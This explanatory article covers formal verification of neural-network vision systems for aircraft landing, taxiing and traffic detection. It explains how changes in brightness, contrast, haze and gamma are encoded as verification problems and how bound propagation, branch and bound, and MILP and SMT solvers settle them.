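# Verifying that aircraft vision models withstand changes in brightness, contrast and uneven illumination

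## What do cameras on aircraft do, and how can a change of light mislead them?

Aircraft manufacturers are developing vision systems that pair a camera with a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following hand-written rules. Such a system could work out an aircraft's position on approach, recognise a vehicle on a taxiway or spot another aircraft in the air. Changes in light make these tasks harder because they alter the pixel values the network receives, even when the shape of a runway, for example, stays the same. The network can then make mistakes on an image that looks unremarkable to a person. Formal verification is the attempt to determine by mathematical proof whether a network's output stays correct across an entire stated range of changes, such as changes in brightness, contrast or uneven illumination.

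### The tasks, and how far the programmes have got

Automatic landing generally depends on radio guidance from ground equipment, which many airports lack. A camera could provide an independent estimate of the aircraft's position. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a public collection of rendered runway images, divides this estimation into three stages. First, a neural network draws a box around the runway. A second network then takes the cropped box and locates keypoints, which are image points with known positions in the world, typically the four runway corners. Finally, Perspective-n-Point (PnP), an algorithm that requires no learning, calculates the camera position and orientation from which those known points would appear at those pixels.

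Boeing has built a prototype that uses 16 keypoints: the runway's corners and its painted threshold and touchdown markings. For each keypoint, its network produces a heatmap, which is a grid of likelihoods, and the pixel with the highest value becomes the keypoint (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*). PnP then fits a single pose to all the points together. If a dark patch makes the peak of one heatmap jump from a corner to a nearby marking, the calculated position can shift even though the other 15 points are right. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and Carneiro (2025) adapted a consistency check from satellite navigation to reject such outputs in flight.

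Keypoints can also be lost near the ground, because the two nearest runway corners leave the picture late in the approach. In *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn, 2026), an Airbus project, only 77.7% of the test images show three or more corners, so the network also predicts the runway's edges and centreline. Airbus announced that it would demonstrate its current landing programme, the Vision Landing Application, at the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. Airbus (2026) describes the programme as research and "far from commercial certification".

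During taxi, pilots steer by hand while following route instructions and watching for traffic. A network can help by classifying what the camera picks up. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, study an Airbus prototype that sorts small image crops into aircraft, vehicle, person or "negative" (no object). Airbus's demonstrator unit, UpNext, started the Optimate programme in 2023. Its test vehicle was a truck with airliner controls, two cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The magazine Aerospace America reported 250 hours of driving at Charles de Gaulle, Toulouse-Blagnac and an Airbus airfield, and added that the company would not share results. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reported in October that the three-year programme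 had ended, with 500 hours on the tarmac.

PilotEye, from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American avionics maker Avidyne, detects other air traffic. According to Aerospace Testing International, it can detect a Cessna 172, a four-seat light aircraft, at two miles (3.2 km). PilotEye has come closer to approval than the other two programmes. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June that the American and European regulators had completed two of four audits and that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year. The pilots' association AOPA still described the process as under way in October 2025, and no approval seems to have followed by autumn 2026.

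Much of Airbus's work goes back to the Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL), which ran from June 2018 to June 2020 and aimed to show that an airliner could taxi, take off and land by image recognition, without ground-based radio guidance. In April 2020 an A350-1000 made fully autonomous runway landings, guided by software from Airbus's Silicon Valley unit (Acubed, *Closed Loop Autonomous Flight Milestone*). Airbus (2020) reports over 500 test flights. About 450 of them gathered raw video for building and tuning the algorithms, and six, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the autonomous functions. Elboher and colleagues, who cut their classifier's images from these recordings, put the number of filmed flights at 400. The Airbus press release doesn't break the flights down by time of day or weather, so it is hard to judge how much the light varies across the recordings.

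### From sunlight to pixel value

Light passes through several stages on its way to a network's input, and each can alter it differently. A simplified model of one pixel's value is

$$x = T\big(k \cdot V \cdot (t \cdot E \cdot R + (1-t) \cdot A) + d\big)$$

where E is the light that falls on the surface, R the fraction that the surface reflects, t the fraction that survives the trip through haze, and A the brightness of the haze itself. V is the share that the lens passes at that point of the image, k combines exposure time and electronic gain, d is a constant from stray light or the sensor, and T is the tone curve that converts the signal into stored values.

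A uniform layer of cloud reduces E by roughly the same factor everywhere. A low sun lights the surfaces that face it more strongly than the rest, and can leave one side of the picture brighter than the other. This resembles a bias field, a smooth multiplicative factor that varies across the image. So does the shadow of a cloud across the runway, provided that its edge is soft at the camera's resolution. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, so a cloud 1,000 m up blurs the edge of its shadow over at least nine metres of ground. But from 3 km out on a three-degree approach, with a camera that spreads 60 degrees over 1,024 pixels, nine metres along the runway fit inside a single pixel. The edge then looks like a step, which no smooth field reproduces well.

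*Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway sensors, explains that haze and fog scatter and absorb light, which reduces contrast and makes edges harder to recognise. In the model above, haze pulls every pixel towards A. Suppose a runway marking has a brightness of 0.8, the asphalt 0.3 and the haze, A, 0.7. If half of the light gets through, the marking drops to 0.75, the asphalt rises to 0.5, and the difference between them halves. This is exactly a contrast perturbation, which multiplies every pixel's distance from a reference value by the same factor. But t, the fraction of light that gets through, shrinks with distance. If half of the light gets through from the near end of a runway 3 km away, only a quarter gets through from the far end at 6 km, so no single factor fits both.

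The lens darkens the corners of the picture (vignetting), which is another bias field, but engineers can measure it once and correct it. Stray light inside the lens can add roughly the same amount of brightness to every pixel, which is a brightness perturbation.

A longer exposure or higher gain makes the picture brighter, but it multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them, so mathematically it is a contrast change with reference value zero. Exposure can change even when nothing on the runway does. For example, when a bright cloud fills half of the frame, automatic exposure darkens the whole image. Values above the sensor's range clip to white, and the lost detail cannot be recovered.

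The effect of a change in light also depends on the camera's tone curve. With the common power-law curve (exponent 1/2.2), doubling the light multiplies the stored value by 1.37. With a logarithmic curve, it adds a constant. The same clearing of the sky is therefore a contrast change in the first camera and a brightness change in the second. Low light also increases sensor noise, as Elboher and colleagues note, so a darker image usually differs from the original in noise as well as brightness.

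Some effects fit none of these forms. Lens flare adds bright shapes whose positions depend on the angle of the sun. A wet taxiway reflects lamps and aircraft, and the reflections move as the camera moves. At night the painted markings fade and runway lights take their place, so the content of the image changes. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, class lens flare and snow as complex changes, well outside the small variations in colour and brightness that verifiers usually handle. They also warn that limits set directly on pixel values may fail to model shadows.

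### What experiments have measured

Few published experiments isolate the effect of light on airport images. The closest recent one is by Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, from Airbus and the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry. They tested a landing pipeline, a keypoint network called YOLOv8-Pose followed by PnP, on images from the LARD 2.0 collection. On 1,000 unaltered images, the median position error was 201 m, or 5.9% in relative terms. For 100 images, a program then searched for the worst combination of camera roll, up to 10 degrees either way, and contrast factor, between 0.7 and 1.4. Within two seconds of searching per image, the median error exceeded 1,000 m. In the widest range they tried, 30 degrees of roll and contrast factors from 0.4 to 2.5, almost every image reached that error.

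These figures come from a deliberate search for worst cases, so they do not predict errors on an average cloudy day. They also mix inaccurate positions with missing ones, because the experiment recorded a fixed error of 5,000 m whenever the network failed to detect the runway or one of its corners. More importantly, contrast never varied alone, so it is unknown how much of the error came from the roll. Theau and Ducoffe intend the contrast factor to represent cloud cover or sun glare. It represents an even layer of cloud fairly well but glare rather poorly.

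Bougacha and colleagues include time of day and weather in the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a landing system is meant to work. Yet their roughly 110,000 images show only optimal weather, because several of the image sources cannot render night or bad conditions. Virtual globes such as Google Earth, for example, have no clouds. Bougacha and colleagues also used two flight simulators that could render such scenes, but left that to future datasets. Theau and Ducoffe credit the same collection with variations in lighting and weather, which is more than Bougacha and colleagues claim.

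Real recordings are more varied. Fritsch and colleagues trained on 6,730 images from 95 airports, taken by day and night and in different weather, and artificially altered colour, contrast and shadows during training. Night scenes are still underrepresented. The paper shows a night approach on which the network finds every visible runway line, but a single image can't establish a success rate for night, and the main accuracy figures combine all conditions.

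Clearer numbers come from studies outside airports. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares several object detectors for driving. Their accuracy fell most at night, less in rain and snow, and hardly at all in fog. One detector, YOLOv8m, lost 0.15% in fog, while another, YOLO11m, lost about 24% in both rain and snow. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports a much larger effect of fog on ground cameras that look for drones in the sky. Across ten levels of synthetic fog, detection accuracy fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest level, with most of the loss in light to moderate fog. Adding foggy images to the training data improved accuracy at every fog level but reduced it by 9.1% in clear air, and accuracy still collapsed in extreme fog.

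The results probably disagree because the objects differed in distance and size. A car 30 m ahead still stands out in fog that hides a small, faint shape against a pale sky. If so, the drone result is the better guide for a system like PilotEye, which has to detect a light aircraft two miles away, and comparing only "clear" with "foggy" would hide how early detection starts to get worse.

### Networks, robustness and proof

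A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights. Elboher and colleagues' classifier takes an image of 32 × 32 pixels, has roughly 8,000 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each of four classes. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If "aircraft" scores 2.1 and the runner-up, "vehicle", scores 1.4, the margin is 0.7. A change of light misleads the network when it pushes that margin below zero.

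A model is locally robust on a given image if its output stays correct, or within a stated tolerance, for every permitted change to that image. For a classifier, this means that the right class keeps the highest score. For a landing system, the tolerance can be in metres. Theau and Ducoffe set it at 1,000 m, which is very loose for an approach that begins 6 km out. A permitted variant of the image that breaks the property is called a counterexample. Because the property is local, a proof covers only one video frame and its permitted variants, and the next frame needs its own proof.

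Why not simply test? Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a classifier withstands brightness shifts b between −0.2 and 0.2, and tries −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Let the margin be

$$m(b) = 0.5 - 100\,\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(b-0.04) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b-0.05) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-0.06)\big]$$

All five tests give a margin of 0.5, but the margin is negative between 0.045 and 0.055 and reaches −0.5 at 0.05. Three ReLUs are enough to produce this dip, and larger weights make it narrower, so a finer grid of tests can still miss a narrower dip. Because a stored pixel has only 256 levels, it is feasible to test every possible brightness shift when a single shift is applied to an unprocessed image. This stops being feasible once pixels can vary separately, since even three possible values for each of 1,024 pixels give about 10^488 images.

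Searching deliberately for failures can also miss large errors. Theau and Ducoffe ran two search methods on the same network with the same limits on roll and contrast. A standard attack that follows the slope of the error uphill stalled at a median error of about 500 m. The other method, which divides up the whole range of roll and contrast, reached more than 1,000 m. An engineer who used only the first method would have concluded that the system stayed within tolerance.

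A verifier is a program that tries to prove that the property holds for every permitted image, or to find a counterexample. Elboher and colleagues ask whether there is any permitted image that the network gets wrong. If the verifier proves that there is none, the network is robust around the original image. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved, although it may return "unknown". A complete verifier settles every query, given enough time. Kouvaros and colleagues, whose verifier is complete, limited each query to three hours, and a query that reaches the limit remains unresolved.

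## How are brightness and contrast changes written as a verification problem?

To check a network against changes of light, a verifier needs three things: a set X of permitted images, the network f, and a condition O that every output has to meet. The network is locally robust when

$$f(x') \in O \quad \text{for every } x' \in X$$

*Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* (Brückner and Lomuscio, 2025) states the problem in this form. For the Airbus runway classifier and a picture of an aircraft, the condition is three inequalities, which require the score for "aircraft" to be higher than the scores for "vehicle", "person" and "negative".

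For Boeing's landing network, Kouvaros and colleagues require each of the 16 heatmaps to keep its highest value at the same pixel. Each heatmap has 112 × 112 = 12,544 pixels, so the condition needs 12,543 inequalities per keypoint and about 200,000 in total. The condition is strict because a keypoint that moves by a single pixel violates it, even if the calculated position of the aircraft hardly changes.

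Elboher and colleagues label the result of a query SAT (satisfiable) when a counterexample exists and UNSAT (unsatisfiable) when none does, so an UNSAT result means that the verifier has proved robustness.

Many verifiers read their queries in a common format called VNN-LIB. A query lists inequalities on the inputs and outputs, and the network is in a separate file. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first version of the format didn't let users state which kind of numbers the network uses. Networks in use run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, while verifiers often treat the values as exact. A 32-bit number between 0.5 and 1 can only change in steps of about 0.00000006. If a proof leaves a margin much smaller than that, rounding could reverse the network's answer in operation. Version 2.0 requires users to declare the number type, so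 the problem is clearly defined even if a verifier rounds wrongly.

### The permitted images

Let pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For an image x, the brightness set is

$$X_{\text{bright}} = \{\, x + b \;:\; -\beta \le b \le \beta \,\}$$

where the same b goes to every pixel. The contrast set is

$$X_{\text{con}} = \{\, \mu + c\,(x-\mu) \;:\; 1-\gamma \le c \le 1+\gamma \,\}$$

A pixel equal to the reference value μ does not change. A factor c above 1 moves other pixel values away from μ, and a factor below 1 moves them towards it. Elboher and colleagues use μ = 0.2585, which they describe as the mean pixel value.

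Some papers use "contrast" for a plain gain, αx, the case with μ = 0. A gain above 1 makes the picture brighter as well as more contrasty. The choice of μ matters, as two pixels of 0.6 and 0.4 show when the factor is 1.2:

| Reference value μ | New pixel values | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.620 and 0.380 | 0.500 |
| 0.2585 | 0.668 and 0.428 | 0.548 |
| 0 (plain gain) | 0.720 and 0.480 | 0.600 |

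The difference between the pixels grows to 0.24 in all three rows, but the overall brightness differs from row to row. The claim "robust to 20% contrast" is therefore incomplete without a reference value.

The Boeing study uses the plain gain. Its table gives ranges for α centred on zero, such as −0.05 to 0.05. Multiplying pixel values by an α in this range would turn every image almost black, so Kouvaros and colleagues presumably mean a factor of 1 + α, which changes the exposure by up to 5%.

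*DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) writes contrast differently, as (x − 0.5s)/(1 − s), with results clipped to the range 0 to 1. This is the contrast formula with μ = 0.5 and c = 1/(1 − s). Since s lies between 0 and 1, this version can only increase contrast, so it leaves out the flat, washed-out pictures that an overcast sky or haze produces.

### Making b or c the only input

*Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2022) explains that most verifiers take a separate interval for each input. Separate intervals describe brightness changes poorly because all the pixels change together. If each of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image is one dimension, the images that a brightness change can produce form a diagonal line segment in that space. Separate intervals would describe a huge box around the segment.

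The usual solution is to place one extra layer in front of the network. This layer takes b as its input and calculates the image from it:

$$x'_i = 1 \cdot b + x_i$$

Here the weight is 1 and the constant is the original pixel x_i. For contrast, the input is c, the weight is x_i − μ and the constant is μ:

$$x'_i = (x_i-\mu)\cdot c + \mu$$

Both changes are ordinary network calculations, a weight times an input plus a constant, so the verifier needs no new methods. The enlarged network has one input instead of 1,024, and the interval −β ≤ b ≤ β describes the set of brightness changes exactly. Brückner and Lomuscio note that such low-dimensional problems are usually easier to verify than problems involving noise.

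The extra layer also makes it easier to see how a network reacts to brightness. Take a unit in the original first layer with weights w_i and constant a. Before its ReLU, it now calculates

$$\sum_i w_i (x_i + b) + a = \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + a\Big) + b \sum_i w_i$$

This is a straight line in b whose slope is the sum of the weights. A unit that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour has weights that sum to zero, so a brightness shift doesn't affect it, while a unit that averages a patch of the image reacts strongly.

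Elboher and colleagues build the brightness layer slightly differently, keeping the original pixels as inputs alongside b and fixing each one at its value in the image. The same enlarged network then works for every image, because only the fixed values change. This doesn't work for contrast, because c multiplies each pixel, and verifiers typically handle sums of inputs with constant weights but not products of two inputs. Either c or the image therefore has to be constant. Elboher and colleagues hold the image constant and build a separate network for each one. They tested 1,145 images this way, though building each network only requires filling in new weights.

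The idea of adding a layer goes back to Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*. They wrote a photometric perturbation as αp + β for each pixel value p, where β is the shift itself rather than its limit, and put it in front of an image classifier. They argued that noise was the wrong way to describe changes in light. In their example, a brightened handwritten digit was 17.16 from the original, measured by the largest change to any pixel, and a digit covered in random noise was 16.02 away, but only the brightened one was still easy to read. A noise ball big enough to include the brightened digit would therefore also include images that no one should expect a classifier to label correctly.

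Kouvaros and Lomuscio translated the extra layer and the network into linear constraints, with additional yes-or-no variables for the ReLUs. They proved that these constraints have a solution exactly when a counterexample exists. They tested the method on 100 handwritten digits and a network of 1,481 units, using five brightness and contrast ranges. For each range, the solver settled at least 97 images within the 200-second limit, with an average time between one and ten seconds. But at most two images were robust, even in the narrowest range, which changed contrast by 1% and brightness by 0.01 to 0.03. That is odd for a network with 93% accuracy, and the number barely fell when the ranges became much wider, so the experiment is better evidence that the encoding works than that such networks are fragile.

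### Brightness and contrast together

Light rarely changes in only one way, so it makes sense to vary b and c at the same time:

$$x'_i = \mu + c\,(x_i-\mu) + b$$

For a fixed image, μ and x_i − μ are constants, so each pixel is a constant, plus a constant times c, plus b. This expression is affine in (b, c), so a single added layer with two inputs can calculate it. The verifier receives a rectangle of permitted values for b and c instead of a single interval.

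The order of the two changes makes a small difference. If the brightness shift comes before the contrast change, the factor c multiplies b as well, and the last term becomes cb. This looks like a forbidden product of two inputs. But one can treat cb as a new input, b*, with the limits

$$-\beta c \le b^* \le \beta c$$

These limits are linear, so the problem is affine again. The permitted values of c and b* now form a trapezoid rather than a rectangle, so a verifier that accepts only intervals has to use a slightly larger rectangle that encloses the trapezoid.

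The same construction extends to bias fields, where several coefficients replace the single factor c. Adding noise to a contrast change is harder because the pixels that c multiplies are no longer constant.

### A two-pixel example, with and without clipping

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and a network calculates x₁ − x₂. The network's answer is correct if the result is positive, so the original image has a margin of 0.2.

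A brightness shift cancels out, because (0.6 + b) − (0.4 + b) is 0.2 for every b. A contrast change multiplies the margin by c, which leaves it positive for every c above zero, whatever the reference value. Noise can lower the first pixel and raise the second. The smallest margin is then

$$(0.6-\varepsilon) - (0.4+\varepsilon) = 0.2 - 2\varepsilon$$

This reaches zero at ε = 0.1, when both pixels equal 0.5. The network withstands any brightness shift but fails under fairly little noise.

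But real images can't be brighter than white. If values above 1 become 1, a shift of b = 0.5 turns the pixels into 1 and 0.9, and the margin drops to 0.1. At b = 0.6 both pixels are white and the margin is zero, and it is still zero at b = 0.7.

Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, include clipping in the added layer. They use two ReLUs per pixel:

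$$\mathrm{clip}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$$

For z = 1.1, this gives 1.1 − 0.1 = 1. For z = −0.2, both terms are zero. A 32 × 32 image needs 2,048 of these ReLUs, two per pixel, but most don't make verification harder when β is small. For example, if b stays between −0.2 and 0.2, a pixel of 0.5 can't reach black or white, so its first ReLU is always active and its second is always inactive.

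The brightness formulas of Elboher and colleagues and of Kouvaros and colleagues don't clip pixel values. In the example, the unclipped set for b up to 0.5 contains the pair (1.1, 0.9), which no camera would store, and lacks the pair (1, 0.9), which an overexposed camera would store. A proof over the unclipped set therefore doesn't carry over to overexposed pictures. This hardly matters for the Boeing network, because the brightness shifts are at most 0.05. But Elboher and colleagues go up to β = 0.5, where every pixel above 0.5 can leave the valid range.

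### How brightness and contrast relate to noise

The noise ball of radius ε contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Every brightness set of size β lies inside the noise ball of the same size. The proof takes one line. If x' = x + b, then for every pixel

$$|x'_i - x_i| = |b| \le \beta$$

Clipping doesn't spoil this, because it never moves a value further from the original pixel. For contrast, subtracting the original pixel gives

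$$|x'_i - x_i| = |c-1|\cdot|x_i-\mu| \le \gamma \cdot \max_j |x_j-\mu|$$

The matching noise radius is therefore γ times the largest distance between any pixel and the reference value μ. If μ = 0.2585 and the image contains a white pixel, that distance is 0.7415, so a contrast change of γ = 0.1 fits inside a noise ball of radius 0.074. For brightness and contrast changes together, the radius is the sum of the two radii.

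If a network is robust to all noise of size ε, it is therefore also robust to every brightness shift of size ε. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two-pixel network shows. When an experiment finds that noise does more damage than brightness shifts of the same size, that result is expected, and only the size of the difference is informative.

An engineer could skip the added layer and verify the noise ball instead. A proof would be valid but often impossible to obtain, because the ball contains many images that no brightness shift can produce, and the network may get some of those wrong. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen call such images spurious counterexamples. The grey pair (0.5, 0.5) in the two-pixel example is one.

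Mohapatra and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. One of their tests used a traffic-sign classifier and changes in lightness, which move the whole image towards black or white on a scale from 0 to 1. When they gave each pixel its own interval, the verifier proved robustness only up to an average change of 0.005. With the added layer, the average rose to 0.134. When they also split the range into smaller parts and verified each one, it reached 0.332. A search over a grid of lightness values found the first counterexamples at 0.365 on average, so little room for improvement remained, and almost all of the classifier's apparent fragility had come from how the problem was written.

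### Haze and colour

Paterson and colleagues model uniform haze by mixing each pixel with a haze colour A:

$$x'_i = (1-h)\,x_i + hA$$

The density h runs from 0 (clear) to 1 (nothing but haze). For a fixed image and haze colour A, the hazed image is affine in h, so h can be the only input. The contrast formula gives the same image when μ = A and c = 1 − h. Because h is the same at every pixel, this haze model suits a small crop of one object better than a long runway.

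They verified each of two small networks against haze on 30 images of speed-limit signs. For every image, the proved haze limit matched the one they had found by testing individual haze levels.

On one image, both networks had the same noise limit, 0.002, but one withstood haze up to a density of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225. On another image, the network with the lower noise limit withstood more haze. An engineer who chose between the two networks by their noise limits could therefore pick the one that performs worse in fog.

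Paterson and colleagues tested their contrast change but didn't verify it. Their parameter s appears in the denominator, so the formula isn't affine in s. This is easy to fix by using the factor c = 1/(1 − s) as the input and adding two ReLUs per pixel for the clipping.

Colour changes need more work because they bend. Mohapatra and colleagues handle hue, saturation and lightness by building the bends out of ReLUs. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, which they number from 0 to 6. As the hue moves around the wheel, the red component stays at its maximum, falls in a straight line, stays at its minimum and then rises again. For a hue u between 0 and 6, its shape is

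$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u-2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(u-4) - \mathrm{ReLU}(u-5)$$

Each ReLU adds one bend to the shape. The added layer then stretches and shifts the shape using two constants taken from the original pixel. Green and blue have the same shape at other positions on the color wheel.

A saturation change is simpler. It scales the distance between each colour value and the pixel's own lightness, like a contrast change with a separate reference value for each pixel. The only bends come from keeping the saturation between 0 and 1. A lightness change has one more bend, halfway between black and white, where colours can be most vivid.

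The Airbus classifier and the Boeing keypoint network both work on greyscale images, so hue and saturation don't apply to them directly. A change in the colour of the light can still alter their input, because each grey value is a weighted sum of red, green and blue. Verifying robustness to such a change would require applying it before the conversion to grey.

### Gamma correction and weather

Gamma correction raises each pixel value to a power g. It brightens or darkens the mid-tones while black and white stay the same, so no combination of brightness and contrast changes can reproduce it. For a fixed pixel, x^g is a smooth curve in g, so a finite number of ReLUs can't match it exactly.

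Mohapatra and colleagues don't treat gamma, but their method accepts any function that a verifier can enclose between two straight lines. This works well for moderate changes. For a pixel of 0.5, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1.25 lowers the output from 0.574 to 0.420. A straight line between these end points is never more than about 0.006 above the curve, and a tangent gives a similarly close lower limit. A proof based on these lines is sound because every true pixel value lies between them. If the gap is too large for a proof, the verifier can divide the range of exponents into shorter pieces.

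Muravev and Petiushko (2021), in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations*, instead apply many random gamma corrections to an image, run the network on each copy and return the most frequent answer. If the true probability of the leading answer is at least 90%, for example, their theorem guarantees that the combined system will keep that answer under any gamma correction with an exponent between 0.39 and 1.82.

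The guarantee applies to this combined system, not to the original network. It is also statistical, because the probabilities are estimated from samples. Muravev and Petiushko allowed a 0.1% chance of error in most of their tests. Their theorem assumes that two gamma corrections in a row equal a single one, which is no longer true once the image is rounded to 256 levels. They corrected for this by adding a second round of random noise, but accuracy dropped significantly. Running a network many times per frame would also require a lot of computation for a landing system that has to process live video in real time.

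Rain, snow and similar changes have no simple formula. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, use a generative model, a network that produces images from a short list of numbers. They look for a direction in which changing those numbers adds a weather effect, and treat the distance along that direction as the input to verify. This brings weather into the same framework as brightness, but the proof covers only images that the generative model produces, so it doesn't apply to real rain if the generated rain looks different from rain on a real camera.

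## How does a verifier prove or refute robustness to such changes?

With the change of light written into an added layer, the verifier has to settle whether the network's margin can fall to zero or below anywhere in the permitted range. Adding one ReLU to the earlier two-pixel network is enough to compare the main methods:

$$m = x_1 - x_2 - 0.75\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

With the original pixel values x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is 0.2. In a brighter image, the ReLU's output becomes positive and the margin shrinks.

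### Interval and symbolic bounds

Bound propagation means computing, layer by layer, limits on the values a network can take. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, gives each value a separate lower and upper limit. For brightness shifts of up to 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0. The input to the ReLU lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so its output is at most 0.2. Together these limits give

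$$m \ge 0 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = -0.15$$

A negative limit doesn't prove robustness, but it doesn't refute it either, because there may be no image that reaches it. No image reaches it here, because the calculation uses x₁ = 0.5 to make the difference small and x₁ = 0.7 to make the sum large, and one pixel can't have both values. Interval propagation takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times, but it loses the information that the pixels change together.

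Symbolic bound propagation keeps that information by carrying formulas in b instead of plain numbers. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then exactly 0.2, and the ReLU's input is exactly 2b. Only the ReLU itself needs an approximation. For an input z between −0.2 and 0.2, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins its two end points:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le 0.5\,(z + 0.2)$$

With z = 2b, the right-hand side is b + 0.1, and so

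$$m \ge 0.2 - 0.75\,(b + 0.1) = 0.125 - 0.75\,b$$

The smallest value, at b = 0.1, is 0.05. It is positive, so the network is robust to every brightness shift up to 0.1.

The calculated limits lose some accuracy at every unstable ReLU, meaning one whose input can be either positive or negative within the permitted range. A stable ReLU is always on or always off, so it is linear over that range and adds no error. In a deep network, the errors from many unstable ReLUs build up, and the final limit can be negative even though the network is robust. Interval and symbolic propagation are therefore both sound but incomplete.

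For shifts up to 0.2, the symbolic limit is −0.1, and this time the failure is real. At b = 0.2, the pixels are 0.8 and 0.6, the ReLU outputs 0.4, and the margin is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so that image is a counterexample. Many verifiers search for counterexamples before attempting a proof because finding one ends the query immediately.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the approximation by dividing the problem into cases. In the example, when b is at most 0, the ReLU is off and the margin is a constant 0.2. When b is above 0, the ReLU is on and the margin is 0.2 − 1.5b, which reaches zero at b = 0.133, the exact limit of the network's robustness to a brighter image.

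The symbolic method alone would also have found this limit, because its straight line touches the ReLU at the end of the range, where the margin is smallest. Noise is a better example of why the split helps. If each pixel can vary independently by up to 0.08, the symbolic limit is −0.02, which neither proves nor refutes robustness. After the split, the margin with the ReLU off is x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. With the ReLU on, the margin is 0.25x₁ − 1.75x₂ + 0.75, and its smallest value is again 0.04. The margin is positive in both cases, so the network is robust to this noise.

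In a larger network, the verifier calculates a limit for each case, discards the cases with a positive limit and splits the others again. Once no unstable ReLU remains, each case is a linear problem that a standard solver can settle, so the method is complete. However, its run time is unpredictable, because thirty unstable ReLUs can produce over a billion cases. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues point out in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids such growth in the worst case.

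### Mixed-integer programming and SMT solving

A verifier can also pass the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser as a mixed-integer linear program, the kind of encoding with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables that Kouvaros and Lomuscio used. Take a ReLU with output y and input z, where z lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero). It receives an extra variable δ, which is 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

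$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le u\,\delta,\quad y \le z - l\,(1-\delta)$$

Setting δ = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces y to equal z. The optimiser searches for a permitted image with a margin of zero or less. If δ could also take fractional values, these inequalities would allow exactly the region under the straight line of the symbolic method. Optimisers start from that looser problem, so close limits l and u greatly reduce the search.

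Mixed-integer programming is exact for ReLU networks, but the encoding grows with the network. For a Boeing image classifier of about 100,000 neurons, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues found that their verifier ran out of memory or time before it had built the encoding. They solved this by using the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer.

SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers combine a logical search over cases with arithmetic. A typical solver first treats each ReLU's output as a variable with loose bounds and looks for any solution to the linear part of the problem. With noise of 0.08, it might find pixel values of 0.52 and 0.48 and a ReLU output of 0.16, which give a margin of 0.04 − 0.12 = −0.08. But the ReLU's input is 0 at those pixel values, so its output must also be 0. The solver therefore splits on this ReLU, checking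 its active and inactive cases separately. It finds that neither case allows a margin of zero or less and returns UNSAT. Some solvers also record which combinations of ReLU states led to a contradiction so that they don't try them again.

SMT solving suits properties with complicated logical conditions, but it has scaled poorly to large networks. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports that the early SMT verifier Reluplex had by then handled only networks with five inputs and about 300 neurons.

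### Why it helps to have few parameters

A verifier can split the range of a parameter instead of the ReLUs. If it cuts the brightness range from −0.1 to 0.1 into five equal pieces, plain intervals are enough to prove the example robust. In the worst piece, from 0.06 to 0.1, x₁ is at least 0.66 and x₂ at most 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. Shorter pieces also make more ReLUs stable. Five pieces per parameter give 25 combinations for two parameters and almost ten million for ten, and the approach is infeasible with a separate parameter for each of 1,024 pixels.

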